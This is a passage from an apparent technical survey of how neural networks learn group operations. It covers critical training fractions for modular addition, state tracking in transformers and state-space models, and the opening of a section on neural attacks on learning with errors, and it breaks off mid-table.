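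| Kunin and colleagues, one frequency at a time | Squaring | Squared | Full table | Close to zero |
| He and colleagues, modular addition | Squaring, with a partial result for ReLU | Cross-entropy | Full table for the proofs | Very small |
| He and colleagues, all finite groups | Squaring | Cross-entropy, simplified for small logits | Full table | Random directions, small output scale |

A typical grokking experiment differs from every row of this table. It trains a ReLU network or a transformer on part of the operation's table, usually with AdamW and ordinary starting weights. The theories explain why training favours single frequencies and matching phases, and experiments with ReLU networks largely agree. But none of the theories proves that a ReLU network will learn these features from a random start, or covers a transformer's attention and learned embeddings.

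Partial data is the most serious omission. Tian's 2025 paper addresses it most fully, with a theorem on how many training pairs are needed to preserve the useful maxima of the energy. With too few pairs, the energy has other maxima, and neurons that converge to them memorise the training data.

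## Working out how many examples are enough

A network that trains on 20% of an addition table may fail to generalise for three reasons. The visible entries may not determine the missing ones. They may determine them, but only for a learner with better assumptions than the network's. Or the network may still be learning the rule when training stops. A measured "critical fraction" of the table can reflect any of these.

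### The first account of a critical fraction

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, offered an early explanation of why networks fail to generalise when trained on less than a certain share of the table. They mostly studied addition of the numbers 0 to 9 with no modulus, and treated a + b and b + a as one entry, which makes 55 entries. Their network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

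Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 and 5 + 9 = 14. If the decoder gets both right and never gives two different vectors the same answer, the embeddings must satisfy

$$E_6+E_8=E_5+E_9$$

Each further training example whose answer has already appeared adds one such equation. Shifting or stretching all the embeddings together keeps the equations true, so ten numbers need eight independent equations to force the embeddings into an evenly spaced line. The embeddings for 7 + 7 then also add up to the vector for 14, and the network gets the sum right without having been trained on it.

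Liu and colleagues calculated that random training sets usually reach this point at about 40% of the table, and their networks began to learn the even spacing at about the same share. This fits a rough count. At 40%, the 22 training entries have about 14 different answers, which leaves about eight equations. The 40% figure is specific to this small table, but for the numbers 0 to 99, the same count reaches the required 98 equations at about 4%. The theory also doesn't apply directly to modular addition, where the embeddings form a circle and the decoder has to map many different vectors to the same answer.

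### Tables with many completions

The count above relies on the assumption that embeddings add. Without an assumption of this kind, the visible entries determine much less. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, study Latin squares, in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a group table. Most large Latin squares are not group tables. There are roughly (q/e²) to the power q² Latin squares of order q, far more than the visible entries can tell apart. If a learner sees a share α of a uniformly random one, its chance of getting at least a share τ of the missing entries right is at most

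$$\left(\frac{2e^2}{q^{\tau(1-\alpha)}}\right)^{q^2}$$

This bound holds for any learner, but it is loose for tables of ordinary size. When a learner sees 30% of a table of order 97, the bound rules out only accuracies above about 84%. The order must reach about 2,200 before the bound rules out an accuracy of 50%.

Real networks did far worse than the bound allows. Gu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 30% of tables of order 97. All 30 runs on relabelled addition tables reached at least 96.9% test accuracy. In 24 runs on Latin squares assembled from random matchings, the networks fitted the training set, but none got more than 0.14% of the test set right. This is below chance (about 1%) because repeating an answer already visible in the same row or column is always wrong. Both kinds of table have about 97% of the possible coefficients nonzero when written as polynomials, so the complexity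 of the formula did not predict the outcome.

They also built tables of order 64 in which each element has two parts, one following addition modulo 2 and the other following a random Latin square of order 32. With about 30% of the table visible, the median network got the first part right on 98% of the missing entries but the whole answer right on only 0.3%. The visible entries contained enough information to do much better. Each entry of the random square appears four times in the large table, so someone who knew the construction could fill in about 65% of the missing answers from other visible entries. When the random part had only eight elements, median accuracy on whole answers rose from 1.7% with 20% of the table visible to 88% with 30%. A table like this has no single critical fraction, because networks learn some parts of the answer from less data than others.

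### Why a fixed kernel needs a constant share

A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, using a similarity measure fixed before training. Networks in the kernel regime behave almost like kernel methods. With one-hot inputs and independent random starting weights, they treat all symbols alike, so they learn addition no more easily than any scrambled version of the addition table. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method that treats all symbols alike needs a constant fraction of the table as training examples, however large the modulus.

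A simplified version of the argument uses only one possible answer, say 0. The kernel has to reproduce a p × p grid with a 1 wherever a + b = 0. With n training pairs, it can only combine n patterns, one per pair. Because it treats all symbols alike, it does no better on the real grid than on the average scrambled one. Apart from their common average, the scrambled grids spread evenly over (p − 1)² independent directions, and n patterns cover at most n of them. The kernel can therefore remove at most a fraction n/(p − 1)² of the squared error. With 30% of the table for modulus 97, at least about 69% of the squared error remains.

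The formal theorem covers more general kernels. It states that when training uses less than some constant share of the table, the expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. However, a predictor with large squared error can still be accurate. One that outputs 0.1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer has 81% of the zero predictor's error and perfect accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem.

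### A kernel machine that groks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, report a result that seems to contradict this theorem. Their Recursive Feature Machine has no neurons and uses no gradient descent, yet it groks all four arithmetic operations modulo 61. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor exactly to the training pairs.
2. Measure which input directions affect the predictor's outputs most, averaged over the training pairs.
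3. Stretch the inputs along those directions and start again.

The training loss is zero in every round. For about eight rounds the test loss and accuracy barely change, and then accuracy climbs quickly to 100%.

The theorem does not apply because the kernel changes in response to the training answers. Mohamadi and colleagues explicitly exclude such kernels, since one can rewrite any learning algorithm as a kernel method if the kernel is allowed to depend on the data.

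A second experiment drops the theorem's other assumption, that the learner treats all symbols alike. The learned stretching matrix has circulant blocks, whose entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random matrix of this form, an ordinary kernel generalised without any relearning. That kernel is fixed in advance, but it does not treat the symbols alike, because the matrix encodes the cyclic order of the residues. With the same transformation, about 650 training pairs (17.5% of the table) were enough for a two-layer network to reach 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs. With plain one-hot inputs, the network had not reached it after 3,000.

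Mallinar and colleagues also argue that grokking cannot in general be a switch from the kernel regime to feature learning, because their machine's features improve steadily from the first round. This shows that grokking doesn't require such a switch, but measurements conflict on whether networks make one. In Mohamadi and colleagues' two-layer networks and transformers, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, and then changed drastically. In Mallinar and colleagues' networks, most measures of feature quality began improving early. They used AdamW with strong weight decay, while Mohamadi and colleagues used gradient descent with a tiny penalty, which could explain the difference.

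### Fewer examples with small weights

Once a network can change its features, it can manage with a shrinking share of the table. Mohamadi and colleagues consider two-layer squaring networks whose width is proportional to p. If such a network fits the training set with nearly the largest margin possible for the size of its largest weight, then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{test error}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}$$

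The exponent 5/3 comes from an argument about adding random noise to every weight. If a network's answers stay the same under a lot of noise, its weights cannot be storing much detail about individual training pairs. The number of examples needed grows with the sum of the squared weights divided by the variance of the noise the network can tolerate. There are about p² weights, so if none is larger than 1 in magnitude, the sum is at most proportional to p². A network with a margin proportional to p tolerates noise with a variance of about p^(1/3), and dividing p² by this variance gives p^(5/3).

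Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs for several moduli. The networks generalised, and, as the theory requires, their largest weight did not grow with p. This result doesn't show that fewer pairs would fail, and a variant of the task suggests that fewer might be enough. In the variant, the network sees three numbers and judges whether a + b = c, and small-weight networks need only about p² of the p³ triples. An ordinary training pair comes with its sum, which gives the answer for all p triples containing that pair, so p² triples hold about as much information as p pairs.

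Gu and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks and the ordinary sum of squared weights. Among networks that reach a margin of 1 on the training pairs, they consider those with the smallest sum. For any Abelian group and any fixed share of the table used for training, the test accuracy of even the worst of these networks approaches 100% as the group grows. The proof relies on a network with about log q frequencies that computes the whole table with a small sum, so the smallest sum that fits the training pairs can be no larger. Networks with sums this small can produce relatively few patterns of errors, and a random training set almost certainly includes a pair from every pattern that covers a fixed share of the table. The theorem does not show that training finds a network with the smallest sum, or how fast the training share can shrink as the group grows.

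### Enough examples to preserve the features

Tian works out how much data the individual features need. Take a group with M elements and an irrep of dimension d_k, and draw n training pairs uniformly at random. If

$$n\gtrsim d_k^2\,M\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the energy function computed from those pairs keeps its local maxima for that irrep. The sign ≳ hides a constant. For modular addition every irrep has dimension 1, so the requirement grows like p log p.

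The logarithm arises because after p log p random draws, about one residue on average has still never appeared as the first input, and a network with one-hot inputs cannot learn about it. Even a very good network therefore needs at least about p log p randomly sampled pairs to get the whole table right. With badly chosen pairs, the useful maxima can vanish. Tian proves that if all the training pairs share one answer, every maximum of the energy is a form of memorisation.

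### Why the formulas don't give a threshold

Ignoring all constants, the two growth rates give these training sets:

| Growth rate | p = 97 | p = 997 |
|---|---|---|
| p log p | 444 pairs (5%) | 6,884 pairs (0.7%) |
| p^(5/3) | 2,048 pairs (22%) | about 99,500 pairs (10%) |

The 22% looks like a realistic setting for modulus 97, but that is partly luck. Taken literally, the error bound of Mohamadi and colleagues requires 100 times p^(5/3) pairs to guarantee 10% error, which is more than the whole table for any modulus below a million. Tian's formula can also overestimate the requirement. For S5, it gives 64% of the table for the standard irrep, which Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned from 40%, and 144% for the six-dimensional one. These results describe how the requirement grows, but the amounts they give are sufficient and may be far more than necessary.

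The growth rates can be tested against measurements. Gu and colleagues looked for the smallest share of the addition table at which all five seeds reached exactly 100% test accuracy within 80,000 updates. If a growth rate is right, the values in its column below should stay constant.

| Modulus | Smallest share | Training pairs | Pairs ÷ p^(5/3) | Pairs ÷ (p log p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33% | 728 | 1.19 | 4.0 |
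| 79 | 25% | 1,560 | 1.07 | 4.5 |
| 113 | 23% | 2,936 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
| 211 | 20% | 8,904 | 1.19 | 7.9 |

The values in the p^(5/3) column are very steady, even though the theorem doesn't cover these networks, which used ReLU and ordinary weight decay. However, Tian reports that in networks with 2,048 neurons, the boundary between memorising and generalising closely followed p log p, both for modular arithmetic and for products of cyclic groups.

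The experimental design may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues kept the width at 512 neurons for every modulus. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that models with a larger hidden size needed less data for modular addition, so the fixed width could have raised the amount of data needed for the largest modulus. Requiring a perfect score from every seed also becomes stricter as the table grows. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that four moduli are too few to settle the exponent.

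### Too little data or too little time

Near the threshold, it is hard to tell whether a network needs more data or more training time. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the equations between embeddings act like springs, and the slowest movement towards even spacing takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weakest pull. When there are barely enough equations, λ is tiny and the embeddings take very long to become evenly spaced; when there are too few, λ is zero and they never do. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) shows the same pattern in modular addition, with the time to generalise falling from 3,500 steps to 500 as the training set grew.

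Longer training does not always help, because a network can converge to the wrong solution. Tian trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 127 with Adam. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, they learned Fourier features, but with 0.005 they converged to memorising features with much higher energy. Changing the learning rate can therefore change the measured threshold even when the data and architecture stay the same.

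Runs that fail close to a threshold are worth rerunning with a lower learning rate and a longer budget. Whether a threshold appears can also depend on the measure. In Mallinar and colleagues' kernel experiments, accuracy rose sharply when the training set reached around 25% of the table, but test loss fell gradually as the training set grew, with no visible threshold.

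## Training on long products of group elements

To fill in an operation table, a network combines only two elements at a time. In the word problem for a group, the network reads a sequence of elements and, after each one, outputs the product of all the elements so far. This is a simple model of state tracking, which means keeping a correct running result while reading a sequence of updates. In this section, xy means x first and then y, to match the reading order.

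For example, an arrangement of the letters A, B and C can be updated by r, which moves the first letter to the end, or by s, which swaps the first two letters.

| Update | Letters | Swap count (mod 2) | Shift count (mod 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ABC | 0 | 0 |
| r | BCA | 0 | 1 |
| s | CBA | 1 | 1 |
| r | BAC | 1 | 0 |
| r | ACB | 1 | 2 |
| s | CAB | 0 | 2 |

The two counts carry the same information as the letters. Each s adds 1 to the swap count. Each r adds 1 to the shift count if the swap count is 0, and subtracts 1 if it is 1. A computer can therefore count the swaps before each r, give that r a plus or minus sign, and add up the signs modulo 3, instead of going through the arrangements one by one. It can do both sums in parallel.

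Test accuracy on long sequences is an estimate, because S5 has more than 10²⁰⁷ sequences of 100 elements and nobody can test them all. Long sequences also test whether a network can apply the group operation to its own earlier results.

### Why five objects are harder than three

A group is solvable if it splits into layers of Abelian groups, as S3 splits into a swap count and a shift count. The groups of permutations of up to four objects are solvable, but S5 and its subgroup A5, which contains the 60 even permutations, are not.

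The difference comes from commutators, products of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, which equal the identity exactly when xy = yx. In S3, the commutator of two swaps is a rotation or the identity, and the commutator of two rotations is always the identity. Nested commutators therefore always equal the identity after two levels. In A5, they can differ from the identity at any depth, which lets a sequence of permutations compute logical operations. Suppose a stretch of updates, x, multiplies to one permutation if some condition holds and to the identity otherwise. Another stretch, y, does the same with a second condition and a permutation that does not commute with the first. The sequence x, y, x⁻¹, y⁻¹ then multiplies to the identity unless both conditions hold, so it works as an AND gate. In A5, the result can feed another such gate, and these gates can be nested to any depth.

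In the 1980s, David Barrington turned this idea into a theorem by proving that any problem in NC¹ translates into the word problem of any finite non-solvable group. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Circuits in the class TC⁰ have a fixed depth, but their gates can take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1. Such gates can count, which is enough to solve the word problem of every finite solvable group.

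Earlier work placed transformers with a fixed number of layers inside TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no such transformer can therefore solve the word problem for A5 or S5 at every length, if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

The limit also assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the length. It doesn't rule out a transformer that handles every sequence of a fixed length, such as 100 permutations, and a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can solve the problem exactly. The limit covers only a single pass through the network, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate results before answering.

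*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised fixed-depth transformer, whose attention averages over the best-matching positions, can solve the word problem for every solvable group.

The hard case occurs in ordinary problems, such as tracking variables that a program keeps swapping. Merrill and colleagues also find it in chess, where they give a sequence of 12 moves that swaps two pieces and leaves everything else unchanged. Tracking such moves is therefore at least as hard as multiplying permutations.

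### More neurons, more steps or more layers

A two-layer network has to combine the whole sequence at once, and Marchetti and colleagues work out what this costs. To multiply k numbers, their construction extends the squaring trick behind Gromov's formula. It uses kth powers and one neuron for every combination of plus and minus signs, so each extra number doubles the count. For addition modulo p, their exact solution has

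$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\left\lfloor\tfrac p2\right\rfloor$$

neurons, and they prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width that networks needed grew in line with the formula.

Associativity offers cheaper solutions. A recurrent network, which updates a hidden state with the same weights at every step, can compute ((x₁x₂)x₃)x₄ by reusing the neurons that multiply two elements. A deep network can compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ side by side and then combine the results. For addition modulo 11, the constructions have these sizes:

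| Numbers to add | Two-layer network | Recurrent network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 neurons | 30 neurons, 1 step | 30 neurons, 1 hidden layer |
| 4 | 200 | 30 neurons, 3 steps | 90 neurons, 2 hidden layers |
| 8 | 5,760 | 30 neurons, 7 steps | 210 neurons, 3 hidden layers |
| 16 | 2,785,280 | 30 neurons, 15 steps | 450 neurons, 4 hidden layers |

Marchetti and colleagues do not prove that training finds the recurrent or deep solutions, but they have partial evidence for recurrent networks. When they trained some on products of two cyclic groups, the weights that carry the state forward separated into one block per irrep, as in the construction.

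### What recurrent designs can track

An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which makes it hard to run in parallel. State-space models leave that function out of the recurrence:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t$$

Two such consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form, so a computer can merge the steps in pairs and then merge the results. The allowed matrices Aₜ largely determine what the model can track.

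Merrill and colleagues prove that state-space models stay inside TC⁰ with either of two common types of transition matrix: a fixed matrix, as in the model S4 (no relation to the permutation group), or a diagonal matrix that depends on the input, as in Mamba. These models look recurrent but have the same conditional limit as transformers.

The experiments used three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, A5, and A4 × Z5, which is solvable but not Abelian. They measured the fewest layers needed to reach 90% accuracy at each sequence length. One layer was always enough for an ordinary recurrent network and for a state-space model with a full, input-dependent matrix. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both non-Abelian groups. The theory predicts this for A5 but not for A4 × Z5, so these models might be failing to learn shallow solutions that exist.

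Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, studied a much easier task, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the input is all 1s, and each 1 halves the state and then adds 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, until rounding makes successive values identical. Any other non-negative multiplier also moves the state in only one direction, so odd and even counts eventually look the same. With a multiplier of −1, the state alternates between 1 for odd counts and 0 for even counts. In general, to solve the task, at least one layer needs a transition matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue (a factor by which the matrix multiplies some direction).

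Mamba and a related model, DeltaNet, allowed only eigenvalues from 0 to 1. Extending the range down to −1 raised both from chance to a perfect score on this task for sequences up to six times longer than those in training.

Counting modulo 3 requires the state to cycle through three values, so a sign flip is not enough. Rotating the state by a third of a turn produces this cycle, and two reflections can make that rotation. DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix I − βvvᵀ, where v has length 1. When β = 2, this matrix is a reflection, and with v = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 it swaps the first two of five coordinates. One DeltaNet layer can therefore make one swap per update, but some elements of S5 require four swaps.

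The experimental results were consistent with this. When every update was a single swap or the identity, one layer of the extended DeltaNet learned to track all 120 states of S5. When any permutation could be an update, no model got whole sequences of 30 updates right. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet handle about 50 permutations.

The result about negative eigenvalues assumes that the network multiplies without rounding. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network that has no negative eigenvalues but still recognises even-length strings, because its arithmetic rounds.

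*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact limit for diagonal models without relying on a conjecture. With finite precision, one layer can track only Abelian groups, even if the diagonal entries are complex. Diagonal matrices commute, so any sensitivity to order must come from the added term bₜ. This term can make different inputs rotate the state about different centres. But rotating the state about one centre and then back about another shifts it, and repeating the shift makes it grow without bound.

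A diagonal model with k layers can track a group if and only if the group has a subnormal series with k Abelian factors. Tracking S3 or A4 therefore takes two layers, and tracking the permutation group S4 takes three. No number of layers is enough for A5.

Training falls well short of this limit. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 elements and tested whether they exceeded 90% accuracy at length 100 or more. The complex diagonal models did so for most Abelian groups. None did for S3 or A4, even with two layers, although an ordinary one-layer recurrent network reached length 1,000 on both. A diagonal model did learn S3 when its weights started close to a hand-built solution, so the difficulty is in finding the solution.

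*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) introduces PD-SSM, which handles A5 with one layer. It multiplies a diagonal matrix by a matrix with a single 1 in each column, which can send any state to any other. Products of such matrices have the same form, so merging steps takes about as much computation as in a diagonal model. The paper compares PD-SSM with Gated DeltaProduct, which uses several reflections per update. Both models were trained on sequences of up to 40 updates and tested on lengths up to 256.

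| Group and number of different updates | PD-SSM | Gated DeltaProduct, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| A5, 2 | 100% | 97.9% |
| A5, 12 | 100% | 60.5% |
| S5, 4 | 100% | 88.7% |
| S5, 8 | 100% | 57.4% |
| S5, 32 | 1.07% | 1.23% |

Each score is the best of three seeds. The number of different updates matters, so success with two updates on A5 is weak evidence of how a model would do on a test that uses all 60 elements.

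### Two mechanisms in language models

We can't tell what a transformer learns just from knowing what it could do. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a million sequences, each of 100 permutations from S3 or S5, usually starting from a pretrained model with 160 million weights. They found two mechanisms in the trained models.

In the associative mechanism, each layer doubles the number of recent updates whose product a position holds. A position holds the product of the last two updates after one layer, the last four after two layers, and up to the last 128 after seven. In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers compute whether the product is even or odd, and the same doubling process computes the rest of the answer.

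Li and colleagues used several tests to tell them apart:

- **Patching.** They changed the first update in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then copied hidden vectors from the original run into the altered run, at one layer and for every position up to some point, and measured how far the original answer came back. In both mechanisms, the prefix they had to copy grew exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, there was also a region in the middle layers where copying restored everything except the parity.
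- **Probing.** A linear readout could recover the parity of the product from fairly early layers of parity-associative models. In associative models it could do so only at the last layer, if at all.
- **Length.** They found the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. Associative models lost the parity and the full answer at the same length, while parity-associative models kept the parity for longer.

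They found no sign that any model multiplies step by step or uses the fixed-depth shortcut available for S3. They warn that their tests can rule out a mechanism but cannot prove that a model uses one.

The order of the training data alone could change whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative mechanism. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models mostly learned the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity-associative mechanism, which is generally worse because associative models tended to converge faster and generalise better to longer sequences.

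### Transformers that track only a coset

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained smaller transformers from scratch and found that most never got past the parity stage, or its equivalent in other groups. These transformers gave the exact product for a short prefix, and then their accuracy settled at a level that depended on the group.

The earlier ABC example shows where the level comes from. Its five updates, r, s, r, r, s, gave CAB. The same updates give ABC in the order r, r, r, s, s and BCA in the order r, s, r, s, r. A model is order-blind if its output depends only on how many times each update occurs. In this example, such a model can use the even number of swaps to narrow the result to CAB, ABC or BCA, but it cannot determine which of the three is correct.

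In any group, exchanging two neighbouring updates changes the product by an element of the commutator subgroup, which the commutators generate. An order-blind model can identify the coset of this subgroup that contains the product, but it cannot reliably pick out the right member. If the subgroup has f elements, guessing within the coset is right 1/f of the time. Zhang and Li prove that for random sequences of length t, the best order-blind model exceeds this by at most

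$$\left(1-\tfrac1f\right)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{\,t+1}}}$$

The commutator subgroup of S5 is A5, so f = 60 and the limiting accuracy is 1/60, or 1.67%. The possible excess over this limit is below 0.9 percentage points at length 17 and below 0.0005 at length 40.

| Group | f | 1/f | Measured accuracy when the coset is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A4 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
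| S4 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. A transformer that scores 1.67% on S5 may be getting the parity right almost every time, since its score is twice the chance rate of 1/120. On A5, which has 60 elements, 1.67% is the chance rate. The commutator subgroup of A5 is the whole group, so it has no nontrivial abelian quotient, like parity in S5, for the model to learn.

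Zhang and Li tested order-blindness directly by shuffling the earlier part of the sequence. In 28 runs on seven groups, this barely changed the models' predictions past the prefix they tracked exactly. Longer training made little difference. After five million training steps, a transformer trained on the group S4 could track only nine elements exactly. Depth may explain much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' pretrained models, which had 12 layers. If each layer doubles the number of elements combined, seven layers are enough for 100 elements, but this transformer's four layers can cover only 16.

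The reason training stops at the coset is less clear. Marchetti and colleagues' theory of two-layer networks suggests one explanation, a bias toward low-dimensional irreps that grows with sequence length. For S5 with one-hot inputs, the theory's score for the sign irrep is 2 times that for the standard irrep with products of two elements, and 512 times with products of ten. One-dimensional irreps like the sign are exactly those that ignore the order of multiplication. But in a control where Zhang and Li gave the features equal scores under this theory, transformers still learned only the order-blind part. Zhang and Li also found that training examples with the same coset but different answers produce weight updates that almost cancel, although their experiments did not show that this causes the plateau.

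With different settings, five of 21 transformer runs tracked a property that narrowed the answer further. One of them, trained on odd permutations from S4, narrowed it to four candidates instead of 12.

Recurrent networks went further and learned differently. A network that takes in one update at a time can track the cosets of any subgroup, because the old coset and the new update determine the new coset. All six successful recurrent runs on A5 went through a stage with about 33% accuracy, when the network was tracking two of the five objects. Those two objects can be in 20 ordered pairs of places, and each pair leaves three possible even permutations, so a guess among them is right a third of the time. All six networks later tracked the permutations nearly exactly, though one then lost this ability.

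To check that the networks used this information, Zhang and Li copied a few directions of the hidden state from one sequence to another. They copied three directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two. Over the next 50 updates, at least 90% of the predictions followed the copied coset. In the networks with three directions, the average states for the 20 cosets formed a nearly regular dodecahedron, a solid whose rotation group is A5.

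### A benchmark with four levels

Many everyday updates are easier to track than permutations. For example, setting a variable to 4 makes its earlier values irrelevant. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* therefore ranks tasks by the algebra of their updates. Its benchmark, StateBench, has sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates at four levels of difficulty. The easier versions are derived from the hardest one, so the number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same.

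The table compares models with 275 million weights, trained directly on 8 to 256 updates, with four commercial models from September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate to DeltaNet that can shrink the whole state, and the version tested here also allows negative eigenvalues.

| Level | Typical update | Transformer trained on the task | Gated DeltaNet trained on the task | Commercial models |
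|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set a constant once | Fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 updates | Strong |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite x with 2 | Fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 updates | Strong |
| Soluble | Add 5 to x, modulo N | Fails on longer sequences | Works up to 64,000 updates | Fall to chance on long inputs |
| General | Swap x and y | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Works up to about 10 times the training length | Fall to chance on long inputs |

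The commercial models fell to chance accuracy on the two harder levels when inputs were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. Open models that had not been trained on the task did worse. Two of them, with seven billion parameters each, scored about 90% on the aperiodic level but were at chance on the general level at every input length.

Gated DeltaNet also solved the soluble level without negative eigenvalues, which surprised the researchers and led them to the rounding construction described earlier.

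The commercial results may reflect accumulated errors rather than an algebraic limit. Overwriting a variable erases earlier mistakes, while adding to it or swapping it carries them forward. A model that made one mistake in every thousand dependent updates would complete 1,000 of them without error only 37% of the time, whatever its architecture. It would help to measure whether the error rate per update stays constant as the input grows.

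### Checking whether a model tracks state

Testing a model only at the training length cannot show whether it learned a general rule or a shortcut that works only at that length. Merrill and colleagues tested at the training length, which suits their question about depth. Shakerinava and colleagues trained on sequences up to length 60 and tested up to length 1,000, which is better for testing whether a model learned the rule. Papers should report both full-sequence accuracy and accuracy at each position, because a model with 99% accuracy at each position would get only 37% of 100-element sequences entirely right if its errors were independent.

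Shuffling the prefix shows whether a model uses order, but only if the group is non-Abelian, since otherwise the right answer doesn't change. If the predictions stay the same after shuffling, the next step is to compare accuracy with 1/f and measure how often the model gets the coset right. For recurrent networks, other subgroups are also worth checking, because an accuracy plateau at 1/3 or 1/24 can mean that the network is tracking only some of the objects.

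Neither test shows whether the network has learned the operation or memorised its table. A5 has only 3,600 pairs of a running product and an update, and Merrill and colleagues deliberately put all of them in the training data. To test for memorisation, one can hold out some of these pairs and test the model on them later. Filtering random sequences would not work, because with a tenth of the pairs held out, about 99.997% of sequences of length 100 would contain at least one held-out pair. It is easier to build each training sequence step by step, choosing only updates that do not form a held-out pair with the current product.

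## Scaling to large moduli and attacks on learning with errors

Cryptographic schemes use far larger modular sums than the tasks described so far, with moduli that can be in the trillions and sums that can have hundreds of terms. Even 16 terms modulo 257 give a table with 257¹⁶, or about 4 × 10³⁸, entries, so researchers again train and test on random samples. Grokking also tends to disappear, because memorising such a small fraction of the possible inputs does little to improve a network's performance. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers on sums of this size and saw ordinary, gradual learning.

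### Fast waves and weak gradients

Multiplication by an unknown number s is the simplest hard case. As a runs from 0 to q − 1, the remainder of a × s modulo q cycles through its range s times, so when s is large, neighbouring inputs have very different answers. In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict this remainder from a, with s fixed. The loss fell in steps, which suggested to them that the networks first learned the inputs whose products wrap around the modulus only a few times. The networks succeeded for moduli of up to 22 bits (about four million), but they needed 10 to 50 examples per residue, enough to memorise every answer. With two inputs and two unknown multipliers, accuracy was above 90% modulo 967 but only 30% modulo 1,471, and every network failed when there were more inputs.

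Adding many terms modulo q is hard for a network even when every multiplier is 1. If N terms are spread evenly between −q/2 and q/2, the standard deviation of their sum is q√(N/12), which is 1.2q for 16 terms and 3.3q for 128. The network has to account for how many times the sum wraps around q. A network that correctly adds 15 of 16 random terms still does no better than chance, because the missing term is equally likely to shift the answer to any residue.

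Suitable weights exist, as the hand-built networks for many terms show, but gradient descent gets little information about where they are. Let a be a list of inputs, s a list of unknown multipliers and a·s the sum of their products. Suppose the network f has to predict the wave y = cos(2πa·s/q). The gradient of the squared loss with respect to a weight θ is

$$2\,\mathbb E\left[f(a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right]-2\,\mathbb E\left[y(a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

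Only the second average depends on s. For uniformly random inputs, the waves for different binary lists s are uncorrelated, so no single pattern ∂f/∂θ can correlate with many of them. With S candidates, the second average is typically at most 1/√S of the size of ∂f/∂θ. There are 75 million ways to place six 1s among 64 entries, so the useful signal is about 1/8,700 of that size, while the random error from averaging over a batch of 250 examples is about 1/16. Saxena and colleagues cite 2017 work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on the limits of gradient-based learning, including for random parities, which are sums modulo 2.

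The argument holds only when there are many candidates and the inputs are uniformly random. A network can therefore do better if most multipliers are zero or if its training inputs are not uniform, and all the successes below depend on one or both of these conditions.

### A secret hidden by noise

Learning with errors (LWE), which Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of finding a secret vector s of n whole numbers from many samples of the form

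$$b=a\cdot s+e \bmod q$$

Each sample has a new random vector a and a new small error e, but s stays the same. Encryption schemes hide messages by adding such noisy products to them. LWE and its variants underlie much post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Here are six samples with q = 17, the secret (1, 0, 1) and errors of at most 1. An attacker sees only the first and last columns.

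| a | a·s + e before wrapping | b |
|---|---|---|
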